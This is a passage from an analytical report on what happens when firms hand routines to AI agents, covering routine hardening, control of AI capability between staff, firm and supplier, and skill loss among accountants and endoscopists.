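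Unlike organisms, firms can also search for better routines. Nelson and Winter expected them to search mainly when results are disappointing, so a profitable firm may keep a mediocre routine for a long time.

Other economists reply that learning and competition eliminate bad methods, so it is reasonable to treat firms as if they maximised profit. *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (Nelson, 1995) reports that most evolutionary economists think this approach explains little about why firms act as they do, and is only a starting point for predicting what they will do when conditions change.

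Some firms are reliably good at changing. David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen (1997) called this a dynamic capability, meaning a firm's ability to build and rearrange its competences as its surroundings change. Winter (2003) distinguished dynamic capabilities from the ordinary ones they change, such as paying suppliers correctly, which let the firm operate now. A team that regularly reviews and redesigns how the firm handles invoices would count as a dynamic capability, but a manager who improvises during a crisis would not, because Winter reserved the term for practised ways of changing. He added that improvising is often cheaper, since a firm has to pay for a dynamic capability even when nothing needs to change.

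An agent could therefore absorb invoice matching completely and leave the firm no better at redesigning it.

### Why a model might harden a routine

One reason to expect a routine to harden is that the model's training data record past practice. A model trained on old cases tends to keep making the old decisions, as with the lowered invoice limit. In *Fading Memories*, Gerlach and Lange (2026) call the growing mismatch between a model and the firm's current circumstances "model drift". They note that people have to repair it, which is harder if the experts who would notice it have left.

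Automated work may also produce fewer accidental improvements. Sometimes a clerk finds a quicker way of working, such as ringing the warehouse first, and her colleagues copy it. Twenty clerks will find more such variations by chance than twenty copies of one model with the same instructions. A model's output varies from run to run, but a chance improvement is lost unless the agent records it or engineers train the model on it.

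Once a model takes over a routine, new data record the model's own choices. Suppose an agent takes over 90 per cent of a firm's invoices and the firm retrains it on the latest two years of records. After one year, 45 per cent of those records are the agent's own work, and after two years 90 per cent are. If the agent always holds a certain kind of payment, the records contain almost no evidence of what happens when the firm pays at once.

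Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) made the general version of this argument in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They assumed that people learn by engaging with their surroundings and reasoning about causes, whereas machine learning relies on statistical analysis. They concluded that replacing human decisions with machine learning risks making a firm's routines less diverse and leaving its members knowing less about why the routines work. Both losses could worsen learning myopia, a tendency to concentrate on what is near and recent.

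Balasubramanian (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a firm with 100 applicants for a job. A model trained on earlier hiring can pick the best five in seconds, but it may pass over an excellent candidate who does not fit the pattern. Managers with different experience might have disagreed about her, and the firm could have learned something by hiring her.

This is a theory without measurements, and Balasubramanian acknowledges that he did not consider generative AI. A language model that reads an unusual application and explains its merits is less bound by past hiring than the statistical models he considered. The problem of missing outcomes remains, because no system learns how a rejected candidate would have performed.

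### Moody's and the model that kept changing

The best-documented case of a routine hardening is at the credit-rating agency Moody's. *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia* (Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, 2022) uses testimony and internal documents from official inquiries into the 2008 financial crisis to reconstruct how Moody's rated mortgage-backed securities, which are investments that pay out from thousands of pooled home loans. The study assumes that a routine consists of people, software and the theories built into the software, so any of these can cause inertia.

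Moody's revised its methods repeatedly. In 2003 it introduced a model that simulated 1,250 possible paths for the economy, and it later built a version for subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers. That version reused the same economic simulation, and analysts based its loss curves on the history of safer loans. Omidvar and colleagues call this bounded retheorisation, meaning that the firm adjusted the model without rethinking the theory behind it.

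They identify three other mechanisms. Assumptions about the data became entrenched, so staff went on trusting lenders' figures while lenders asked borrowers for less and less documentation. The simulated futures gave analysts confidence, although the simulation gave little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, because earlier falls had been confined to individual states. Finally, responsibility was split between the mathematicians who built the simulation, the analysts who set its parameters and the committees that adjusted its results, with nobody in charge of the whole.

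In July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities issued a year earlier, and three months later it downgraded another 2,506 slices of such securities. Moody's had constantly modified its routine but failed to adapt, which Omidvar and colleagues call dynamic inertia. They compare it to a spring that absorbs each stretch until it snaps.

The Moody's case is weaker evidence against AI than it looks, because people chose the model's assumptions and committees sometimes gave a security a better rating than the model supported. Issuers also paid Moody's for its ratings, which gave it a commercial reason to be less rigorous. Still, the case shows that a firm can keep updating a model without making the changes its routine needs. Moody's chief credit officer testified that years of success may have led managers to "merely fine-tune the existing system".

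### A market run by AI strategists

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026, *Strategy Science*) uses a mathematical model to examine whether hardening could happen even if the AI learned perfectly from everything it saw. In the model, each firm in a market has its own AI agent, which chooses the firm's business model from a finite set of options, possibly trillions. The agent predicts results over a limited number of periods, picks the option with the highest predicted value and updates its predictions from what happens. It sees results only for options it has chosen. The other assumptions favour the AI, which even has a correct theory of the firm's results among those it considers.

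Neshenko and Ryall prove that such a market almost surely settles, in finite time, into an approximate self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent then makes the best choice given its predictions. Those predictions are nearly perfect for the options it chooses, but they can stay wrong forever for options it has never tried.

They illustrate this with two firms that choose how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Both firms start with the same mistaken beliefs. The table shows what one firm initially expects to earn from each quantity, and what it would actually earn while its rival makes 22.5 units, ignoring noise in the observed price.

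| Quantity | Profit the agent expects | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 837 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 778 | 1,125 |
| 45 | 534 | 1,013 |

Both agents choose to make 22.5 units, the same amount they would choose if they had agreed to keep prices high. The results exceed their expectations, so they keep making that amount. Neither tries making 30 units, so neither discovers that it could earn more that way.

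A manager can restart the learning by adding a new business model to the catalogue. Whether she should depends on how good things already are. In slightly simplified notation, a search for a cheaper way of working pays only if

p · δᵈ · (2w − 1) · s/(1 − δ) > K + c + p · (1 − δᵈ) · V

Here p is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the saving per period, and δ is today's value of one euro received a period later. The market takes d periods to settle again, and w is the manager's estimate of the chance that it returns to high profits. K is the cost of searching, c the expected cost of disruption, and V the value of carrying on as before.

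The cost of searching rises with V, the value of the existing business. With p = 0.5, δ = 0.9, d = 1, w = 0.75 and s = 2, the left side is 4.5. If the existing business is worth 40, the last term on the right is 2, and searching is worthwhile as long as K and c total less than 2.5. If the business is worth 100, the last term is 5, and the manager should not search even if searching is free. The better the agents perform, the less reason she has to disturb them, much as Nelson and Winter expected of firms that are doing well.

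The proof applies to business strategies, and two of its assumptions matter when it is applied to routines. Neshenko and Ryall assume that only people can sense that the catalogue is incomplete and add to it. They support this partly with AI's poor scores on the abstract puzzles of the ARC tests, but those scores are out of date. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified a perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra on the newest version, with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. In Neshenko and Ryall's model, agents also have no reason to experiment once they expect a familiar choice to work best, but an engineer could instruct an agent to try something else now and then.

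### The case for faster change

People also become set in their routines, so the fair comparison is between models and human firms as they are. Neshenko and Ryall cite earlier research in which managers invested too little in improving their processes because they never saw what the improvements would have earned. Levitt and March described competency traps, in which success with an old method keeps an organisation from changing to a better one.

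Agents have advantages over human staff when a routine has to change. A firm that revises a shared rule can change the behaviour of every connected agent the same afternoon, whereas it would have to retrain clerks office by office and check that they had not gone back to the old way. Agents also have no status to defend, although a new routine may still upset a truce between the people around them.

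The largest advantage is that a firm can run experiments. A firm with 10,000 invoices a month could process a random 2 per cent of them differently and have 200 results to compare. In the example of the two producers, a few trials at 30 units would probably expose the mistake. Trials of a whole business strategy are slow and expensive, so the proof of lock-in is more worrying for strategy than for invoices. Microsoft's SkillOpt already automates something like variation and selection for skill files, but it can select only for what its scores measure. Scores can be precise and still measure the wrong things, as happened at Moody's.

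Updating every agent at once also removes useful variation. If each office handles a case slightly differently, managers can see which way works best, and a bad idea does limited damage. A firm that wants to keep these benefits with agents has to maintain different versions on purpose.

### Fifty simulated years

In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) tested how a company made up entirely of AI roles behaves when technology keeps changing. The simulated firm went through nine eras from 1990 to 2040 and was told to reinvent itself for each. In every era, three departments wrote proposals, a critic called the Red Team attacked them, and a chief executive decided what the company should become. A judge then described what had happened and scored the decision. The judge also added lessons to the firm's lasting memory, a "Playbook" that later proposals had to cite or dispute.

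Ghosh ran the whole history four times and counted how often the firm changed its identity between eras.

| Run | Lessons in the Playbook | Changes of identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40, mostly on technology and market structure | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | 9, on market structure and buyers | 8 of 8 |
| 3 | 9, on buyers, regulated work and evidence | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | 15, all on how to validate an idea | 3 of 8 |

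In the fourth run, the lessons required the firm to measure a baseline, find a paying customer and set conditions for stopping before any test. It ran small manual pilots for fifty years and never built a product. The first firm's memory was more flexible. That firm had rejected comfortable options that later grew into large businesses, and the judge then softened the lesson "suspect comfort" to "judge on market pull".

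The pattern suggests that what a firm stores for its agents may affect how readily they change, but the design cannot separate the effect of memory from that of the Red Team. The fourth firm was also the only one whose Red Team had its own lasting context, and that Red Team set numerical hurdles in every era, such as stopping unless 3 of 10 support managers confirmed a problem. Those hurdles could have produced both the cautious lessons and the lack of change. The high counts in the other runs are unsurprising, since the rules required a firm to argue for keeping its old business.

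Frequent change also does not mean good adaptation. The judge rated the firm higher on recognising what was coming than on choosing what to build in all 24 eras that it could compare with real history. In 1990, for example, one proposal in the first run named hypertext and an index across networks, but the board chose a mail gateway, which was closer to what the firm already had. Established human firms often make the same kind of mistake.

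Ghosh, the sole author, acknowledges further limits. There were only four runs, and the last three probably had access to records of the first. In each run, the same model played the firm and judged it, and that model already had information about how the history of computing turned out. Scores rose over time in every run, but the judge's ratings of suspected hindsight rose too, which makes the higher scores poor evidence of learning. The fourth firm even had the highest average score for the historical eras, because the scoring rewarded caution.

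### Telling adaptation from hardening

The number of updates is a poor guide to whether a routine can still change, as the Moody's example shows. Visible novelty is also a poor guide, because in Neshenko and Ryall's model a locked-in firm can keep launching successful new products if its one unchanging strategy is to develop them. Firms could use event logs to count new sequences of steps, but that count might fall only because agents make fewer mistakes than clerks did.

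A better test uses changes that nobody tells the agent about, such as a supplier starting to split its deliveries. If a firm introduces agents at some offices before others, it can measure how long each office takes to change its practice and whether results then recover. Faster recovery with agents would be evidence that delegation helps the firm adapt, provided the measured time includes the time people spend spotting the problem and correcting the agents.

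Random trials can detect hardening before anything goes visibly wrong. In a small, random share of cases, the firm records the result the agent predicts for an option it would normally reject, then takes that option. If the results are as poor as predicted, the agent's narrow range of behaviour is justified. If they are repeatedly better than those of its usual choice and the agent still doesn't change its practice, the routine has hardened. Moody's could have run a similar check before 2007 by examining the documents behind a random sample of loans, but its staff trusted the lenders' data and thought this unnecessary.

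## Who controls the capability: staff, firm or AI supplier

The corrections and test cases that keep a delegated routine up to date are also valuable outside the firm. An AI supplier could use them to improve a model it sells to the firm's competitors, and the clerk who makes the corrections may be training a system that weakens her position. These problems hardly arose when routines were held in staff's knowledge and habits, because nobody could easily take a routine elsewhere.

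### Why routines were hard to copy

A rival that buys the same machines as a firm and hires a few of its people can still fail to do the same work. Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, traced this to the form a firm's knowledge takes. Part of it is information, such as who knows what, and part is know-how, such as how to organise a research team. Individuals hold this knowledge, but it also shows in how they regularly work together. A competitor that hires a firm's buyer gains his knowledge of suppliers but not the help of the warehouse supervisor who answers his questions.

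Firms find it hard to copy even their own routines. A firm that opens a second plant has to rebuild the cooperation there, which is quicker if its methods are written down. But rivals can use the same text, so writing methods down to help the firm grow also makes it easier to imitate.

Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, tested whether what helps a firm transfer a capability also helps competitors imitate it. Firms transferred a capability faster if they had codified it and could teach it easily. The speed of imitation depended on other things, mainly how much of the manufacturing knowledge competitors already shared and whether the owner kept improving the product or process. Codification therefore seems to have helped owners more than imitators. This result may not hold for AI, because a manual needs a competent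 reader, while an agent can carry out a skill file as soon as someone copies it.

Chains such as McDonald's make copying their whole strategy. Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, described two phases: the firm first explores until it has a business model that works, then stabilises it and reproduces it on a large scale. Ideally, the firm would copy the "Arrow core", which Foss (2009), in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core*, explains as the full and correct specification of the features worth replicating and the settings they suit. In practice it has only a template that approximates the core, so it can't be sure which details matter. *Reproducing Knowledge* followed the units of a large franchise organisation and found that those that departed from the template were more likely to fail, which suggests that the safest course was to copy even the details that seemed pointless.

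### When the routine is in a file

Files and model weights make the second phase, copying the routine, much easier. A copied agent reproduces every detail of its part of the routine, including details whose importance nobody has recognised. The first phase is as hard as before, because someone has to find a way of working worth copying and judge where else it will succeed.

Easy copying also helps outsiders, but some gain more than others. A rival manufacturer has little use for the fact that a certain driver leaves goods at the second site, but a company that sells to the firm could add EUR 249 to every invoice if it learned that nobody questions differences below EUR 250. That limit took no special skill to set, but it may need more protection than anything else in the file.

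### What staff give up when they explain their work

Kogut and Zander treated the firm as a community that shares knowledge. *Knowledge-Based Approaches to the Theory of the Firm* objected that a theory of organisational knowledge alone can explain little about why firms exist. The objection matters here because not all members gain when one shares what they know.

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. A buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for nothing, as PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* recounts. An employee whose manager asks her to record her know-how is in a similar position. She can't prove its value without explaining it, and after that she has little left to bargain with.

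Suppose a buyer earns EUR 4,000 a year more than a newcomer would because he knows the suppliers, and he expects to stay for five years. If recording what he knows allowed the firm to replace him with a newcomer and an AI agent, he could lose up to EUR 20,000. He might still agree if the agent saved him from answering the same dull questions every week, or if the firm paid him to keep the agent's information up to date. Otherwise he has a reason to hold back, and he can do so while answering every question truthfully, for example by not mentioning an agreement made by telephone that nobody asked about.

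A firm can try to get round this by logging the buyer's keystrokes, messages and screens. The logs would capture much of what he does, but only some of his reasons. If he objects to the logging, he can settle more things by telephone, which would leave the records poorer than before. Recording can also upset a truce between departments, since a written rule shows each side what the other has been getting.

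Staff do not all benefit equally from teaching an AI system what they know. In the customer-support study, the assistant learned mostly from the top performers' chats, and novices gained most from it. If a company ranks its workers against one another for bonuses, teaching the assistant hurts its best people but poses almost no risk to new recruits.

The education writer Stephen Downes objects to the vocabulary executives use to discuss this. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, writes that a company has "human capital" as well as the AI capability it builds and owns. Downes replies that the people who matter in this picture are the owners who run companies, and that everyone else appears as something they own. The complaint is a little unfair, because a firm cannot own the judgement of the buyer it employs, who can take it to a competitor. But a trained system stays when an employee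 leaves, so moving knowledge from employees into the system shifts power towards the employer.

### Nadella's case for the firm

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has made the fullest argument that a firm can keep control of the capability. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a firm unable to put its tacit knowledge into the weights of a model it controls has no sovereignty and is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere" (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). He considered the data centre's location far less important. Citing David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, he argued that firms, like countries, prosper by preserving what they do distinctively well.

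Satya Nadella's June essay, most of which *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reproduces, sets out a programme for firms to build and own AI capability, which he calls "token capital". This capital grows through a loop in which people set goals and judge results, the firm tests models privately against the outcomes it cares about, and the models train on records of its real work. Each improved workflow then yields better training material. Nadella expects this to make human capital more valuable, because people still have to set the direction. His test of control is whether a company can replace a general model without losing the "company veteran" expertise in its own system.

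In his July essay, Nadella argues that ordinary use of AI is dangerous. He reverses Arrow's paradox, so that the buyer rather than the seller gives knowledge away. A company pays for a model and must also reveal what the model needs to know to be useful. The most revealing material is what he calls exhaust, which includes prompts, tool use and especially corrections. Over time, the AI supplier learns more about the customer, while the customer learns little about what the supplier has learned. Suppliers also train on public data while restricting customers from training their own models on a model's outputs. Nadella proposes a boundary that none of the firm's material crosses without its consent.

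The argument is strongest for corrections. A model trained on every accounting textbook still lacks information about when this firm would pay a disputed invoice, which a clerk's correction supplies. NotCo's chefs passed on some of their tacit knowledge in the same way. If another company keeps the corrections, the firm is paying its own experts to train that company's product.

His claim that the asset compounds is weaker, because the supply of corrections shrinks as the system improves. An agent that handles 90 per cent of 10,000 invoices correctly generates up to 1,000 corrections, but at 99 per cent it generates at most 100. Each remaining correction may be more informative, since it involves an unusual invoice. PPC Land notes that the July essay cites no research on how much value leaks through the exhaust and does not explain how a small company without engineers would build the protections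 it recommends.

Microsoft also has a large commercial interest in the answer. It sells the kind of private cloud environment and model-switching software that Nadella recommends, although it has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). It also earns money from hosting openly published models (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out*). It will lose its exclusive access to OpenAI's research and models in the early 2030s (The Irish Times, 2026, *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns*), so it gains if customers stop depending on any single AI laboratory. These interests are a reason to apply Nadella's test to Microsoft's own service, though they don't make his argument wrong.

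### Changing the model and keeping the expertise

Whether a firm passes the test depends on where it stores its knowledge. The table shows what would probably happen to the knowledge in each place if the firm changed AI suppliers.

| What the firm has built | After a change of AI supplier |
|---|---|
| Private tests | Usable at once with the new model |
| Rules and skill files | Usable, though wording tuned to the old model may work less well |
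| Logs and corrections | Usable if the firm can export them and may train on them |
| Adapted weights | Tied to the old model, so the firm has to train the new one |

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella called private tests perhaps the most important intellectual property a firm creates, which fits the first row. He also agreed with the interviewer that the deep customisation Microsoft was offering worked only with Microsoft's own models. He said a customer could tune an openly published model elsewhere and bring it into Microsoft's Copilot, and could run several suppliers' models through the same software. But a company that had tuned a Microsoft model on its own expertise would have to repeat the training if it left.

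Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026) asks whether Nadella's plan solves the problem of concentrated power or merely moves it. The company that runs a customer's cloud, office software, staff log-ins and agent controls can itself become a choke point. Owning a model's weights is of little use if they run on only one platform. A firm might be free to change its model every month and still find it prohibitively expensive to leave the platform that its logs, permissions and tests depend on.

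Openly published weights give a firm more independence, because it can run the model on its own computers and keep the data generated by its use there. Nolan cites Vercel, a company that routes requests to AI models, as saying that open models account for 29 per cent of its traffic. These models are often much cheaper, so the figure does not show how many customers chose them for control.

### What AI suppliers may learn from their customers

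The fear behind Nadella's essays is that an AI supplier will learn a trade from hundreds of customers and sell that knowledge to their rivals. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, has made the same accusation more bluntly, and Nolan notes that the accusation also suits Karp's business. Nadella says AI companies commonly reserve the right to learn from customers' usage and interactions. Their right to do so depends on the contract, and the marketing software terms that PPC Land collected are more restrictive than Nadella implies.

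When HubSpot, which makes customer relations software, launched a connector to Anthropic's Claude, its documentation stated that Anthropic does not train on data shared through the connector, with exceptions such as when customers choose to give feedback or opt into training programmes. Reddit committed in its August 2025 advertising terms that the companies supplying its language models would not train them on advertisers' material.

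The exception for feedback matters because Nadella considers feedback the most valuable material. Depending on the firm's plan and settings, a clerk who marks an answer as wrong and types in the right one might release a correction that the contract would otherwise protect. Her managers may never have told her this, even if they negotiated the contract carefully.

Companies between the firm and the AI supplier can also collect data. In July 2026 HubSpot published terms with two separate settings. One controlled whether a customer's data helped improve HubSpot's AI models. The other covered "enrichment", which used data from participating customers' accounts to build a shared commercial dataset. Customers questioned how the settings interacted, and HubSpot withdrew the terms within four days. A firm that checked only whether its data would train a model could have missed the shared dataset.

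These three sets of terms show that a business can obtain a promise that nobody will train on its data, but they come from one industry and cannot establish what AI suppliers in general do. They do not support treating the transfer to rivals as an established fact. The contracts also leave room for the supplier itself to compete, because even a supplier that never trains on its customers' documents can see which services sell and build a competing product on that knowledge alone.

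An AI supplier can also learn a trade without using any customer's data, by paying people who know it. Professionals already write realistic tasks and judge answers for AI tests such as APEX-Agents, and similar material can train a model. A retired buyer could explain how manufacturers usually settle disputes over pallets without revealing confidential prices. Terms on data use therefore protect knowledge specific to a firm much better than knowledge common to its trade.

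### Kemp's theory of situated AI

Even if nothing leaks, competitors may end up with the same capability because they rent similar models and handle similar invoices. Kemp's *Competitive Advantage Through Artificial Intelligence* sets out a theory of when AI can give one firm an advantage over others, beginning with three obstacles. AI is generic, because the same kind of network given the same data will reach the same logic at Spotify as at its rival Pandora. It is explicit, because it has to exist as data and instructions on a machine, where intruders and departing employees can copy it. It is myopic, because a budget airline's pricing system might correctly calculate that a customer would pay $2,000 for a short flight without accounting for how that fare would contradict the airline's strategy.

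Kemp's answer is situated AI, which a firm ties to its own experience, structure and relationships through three activities:

- **Grounding** means choosing which of the firm's experiences the AI learns from, and sometimes creating new ones. Booking.com, for instance, offers customers experimental deals to discover their preferences.
- **Bounding** limits what competitors' AI can learn, through security, confidentiality agreements with staff and vendors, or control of scarce data. Universal Music tried this when it asked Apple Music and Spotify to stop bots from collecting its artists' recordings.
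- **Recasting** means continually adjusting the AI and the routines around it so that they fit the rest of the firm.

Exclusive data does not give a firm control of a capability if a rival can train a similar model on other data. Facebook's collection of holiday photographs is unique, but a model trained on another large collection would behave similarly, because the two would contain much the same patterns. The same may be true of two manufacturers' invoices. A confidentiality clause then gives limited protection, because a vendor can help a rival just by telling it what kind of data worked.

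Kemp expects examples labelled by the firm's own staff to be harder for rivals to match. The labels contain the right answers without the reasons, and if staff discuss difficult cases, the answers reflect a shared judgement that no single employee could take elsewhere. A rival would have to assemble the same group to reproduce them. This applies Kogut and Zander's argument about cooperation to training data. Staff also gain some bargaining power, because the firm needs them to keep labelling.

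No measurements support the theory, and parts of it are out of date. A current language model given the airline's strategy could easily flag the $2,000 fare. Kemp also argues that informal contact with colleagues can make a new employee's general skills specific to the firm, but not a machine's. Agents that read colleagues' messages and keep notes on their corrections have narrowed that difference. Kemp's description of AI as explicit knowledge is also hard to reconcile with Chatterji and colleagues' idea of tacit machine knowledge, but this matters little for control, because a thief can copy a model's weights even if nobody understands them.

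Kemp's argument about relationships is more convincing. The note about full pallets is useful because a particular supplier and buyer made an agreement and both keep to it. A competitor that stole the note would know about the agreement but would have no such agreement itself. An agent's knowledge of the firm's dealings is most secure where its usefulness depends on other people's willingness to deal with the firm.

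### Evidence that would separate the outcomes

The most direct way to test the firm's advantage would be to compare a model trained on its own cases with one trained on a similar company's. If the two perform equally well, any rival with a decent archive can build an equally good agent. Clearly better results from the firm's own data would support Kemp, provided they also led to lower costs or fewer disputes.

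The firm could test whether it or its AI supplier controls that advantage by moving a copy of the system to another supplier's model and recording how much time and money it takes to regain the old score. The trial should include moving the logs and permissions off the platform, since these may cost more to replace than the model. Few companies will want to pay for this while everything works, but testing a single routine would be enough to learn from.

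It is much harder to detect whether an AI supplier passes on what it has learned from a firm. The firm could include a harmless invented convention in its corrections, then check from an unconnected account whether the supplier's later models follow it. Finding the convention would be strong evidence that the supplier had passed it on, but not finding it would prove little, because a model can learn from thousands of customers without repeating anything recognisable from one of them. Audits of the data used in training would provide better evidence, and large customers could demand them in their contracts.

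A company can study the effect on staff by measuring their pay and how openly they share what they know. If it has many offices, it can introduce an agent at some of them first and compare how the wages of experienced workers and newcomers change. It could also pay staff for useful corrections to the agent at a randomly chosen half of the offices. If staff there report many more unwritten agreements and exceptions, staff at the other offices probably knew of similar ones and had no reason to mention them.

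## What delegation does to human skill

Staff can correct or teach an agent only while they still know how to do the work. Nelson and Winter's theory predicts that people lose skills they stop using, but it barely covers people who feed data to a machine and approve its results. The most detailed evidence about such people comes from an accounting firm that automated a difficult task and later switched the software off.

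### Fixed-asset accounts at AccComp

A company's fixed assets are things it keeps for years, such as buildings, machines and cars. Accountants spread the cost of each one over several years as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation on its tax return. Unless somebody tracks the differences, they build up and become hard to trace. The law and the tax office offer little practical guidance, so accountants learn the task mostly by doing it.

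*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a firm it calls AccComp, which did this work for its clients and had nearly 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by the same group, gives a fuller account.

In 2008 AccComp introduced specialised software for fixed assets. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures for both the accounts and the tax return. It also produced a report laid out like the official tax form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its developer updated the software whenever the law changed.

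In 2015 AccComp's senior managers withdrew the software to simplify the firm's computer systems and replaced it with a general accounting system that had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants asked for some of the old features, but they could not say exactly what they needed, because they did not know everything the software had been doing. One function the firm left out, which people had described as a "luxury feature", turned out to be the one that allocated the differences in depreciation.

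Nobody did the allocation by hand because nobody knew it had to be done. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. AccComp had to bring in the software company's consultants to trace the differences and correct the reports.

The researchers found the case by accident in 2016, while interviewing accountants about automation. By 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at AccComp, two at the software company and one at the national association of accounting firms. They reconstructed the history from these people's memories, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after. The 2018 report based its main findings on only three people who had used both systems. One of them had never done the task by hand, so the software had kept her from learning it in the first place. The firm used the software for over a decade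 according to the first report, but for seven years according to the second.

### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with four feedback loops, all of which start from the fact that the task is a burden:

1. Close attention builds skill, and skill makes the task easier. This takes a lot of practice.
2. Relying on the software makes the task easier at once.
3. Reliance makes people complacent, so they pay less attention and lose skill. They would now find the task harder without the software, which makes them rely on it more.
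4. Reliance also improves the firm's results. Managers become complacent and stop enforcing training, and the staff's attention falls further.

At AccComp, the accountants stopped thinking about the steps the software performed, lost interest in changes to tax law, and sent reports to the tax agency without checking them. The firm had tried to prevent this by making one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and training the others. But one of her colleagues recalled not paying attention during the training because the software already contained the new rules. The accountant in charge of the training left soon after the firm withdrew the software, and the firm lost much of its remaining expertise.

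Nobody noticed the loss of skill because the software worked correctly. The tax office asked fewer questions, and when it did ask one, an accountant could paste in the software's answer. AccComp never assessed its accountants' skill in this task. The software could explain its calculations, and this reassured people, although they rarely opened the explanations. One accountant insisted afterwards that "there was no danger", because the software worked.

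If this explanation is correct, a highly reliable agent will erode skill more than one whose frequent mistakes keep its supervisors alert. The researchers showed their diagram to professional accountants, who said it fitted their experience. Their agreement makes the loops plausible, but showing that complacency caused the loss of skill would require a comparison with firms that kept up their training.

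### Learning the task again

The accountants opened old client files that the software could still display, and copied its tax form into a spreadsheet to work out how the software had reached its figures. They studied the tax rules and the software's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. AccComp held workshops on sample cases and sent staff on outside courses, this time with compulsory attendance. The accountants also wrote their own manuals.

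By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The team leader remembered "really excruciating times". One accountant, who had previously handled fixed assets on the side, now spent most of her time on them and disliked the change. A manager saw one benefit in regaining the skills, since someone who has forgotten how the calculation works will not be alarmed when the software gets it wrong.

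The accountants had a lot of help that staff at another firm might lack. Tax law is public, the old software still opened, and its makers were willing to sell advice. If everyone in accounts payable forgets what a previous buyer agreed with a supplier by telephone, they may have no way to relearn it.

### Doctors who find fewer polyps without AI

A larger study tried to measure the loss of skill in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

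*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, whether the AI was on depended on the date of the examination. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, 1,443 in all. The 19 doctors involved had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

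The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

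Lost skill seems an incomplete explanation, because even with the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, below the 28.4 per cent that the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Either the AI helped less than it had in earlier trials, or something else about the patients or the work had changed.

Three months is also a short time to forget a skill built up over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Lost attention would harm patients as much as lost knowledge would, but attention might recover much faster.

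A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such fall. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

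| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Almost all of the gain that the inexperienced Norwegian doctors seemed to keep disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven doctors had below-average detection rates at the start and did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The trial also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

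Even so, the trial is evidence against a large loss. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31 per cent after adjustment. The Norwegian results are compatible with no fall, or with a fall of at most 24 per cent for experienced doctors and 21 per cent for inexperienced ones. The difference may be partly because AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they had less reason to rely on it.

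Other colonoscopy studies lean towards no loss of skill, though their designs are weak. *Reply to Henry and East* (Okumura et al., 2026) defends a long-term study in which detection held up, and doctors with high detection rates stayed at their improved level when they worked without AI. These doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, so it is hard to tell how exposure to it affected them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained without it, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

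### Students, programmers and office workers

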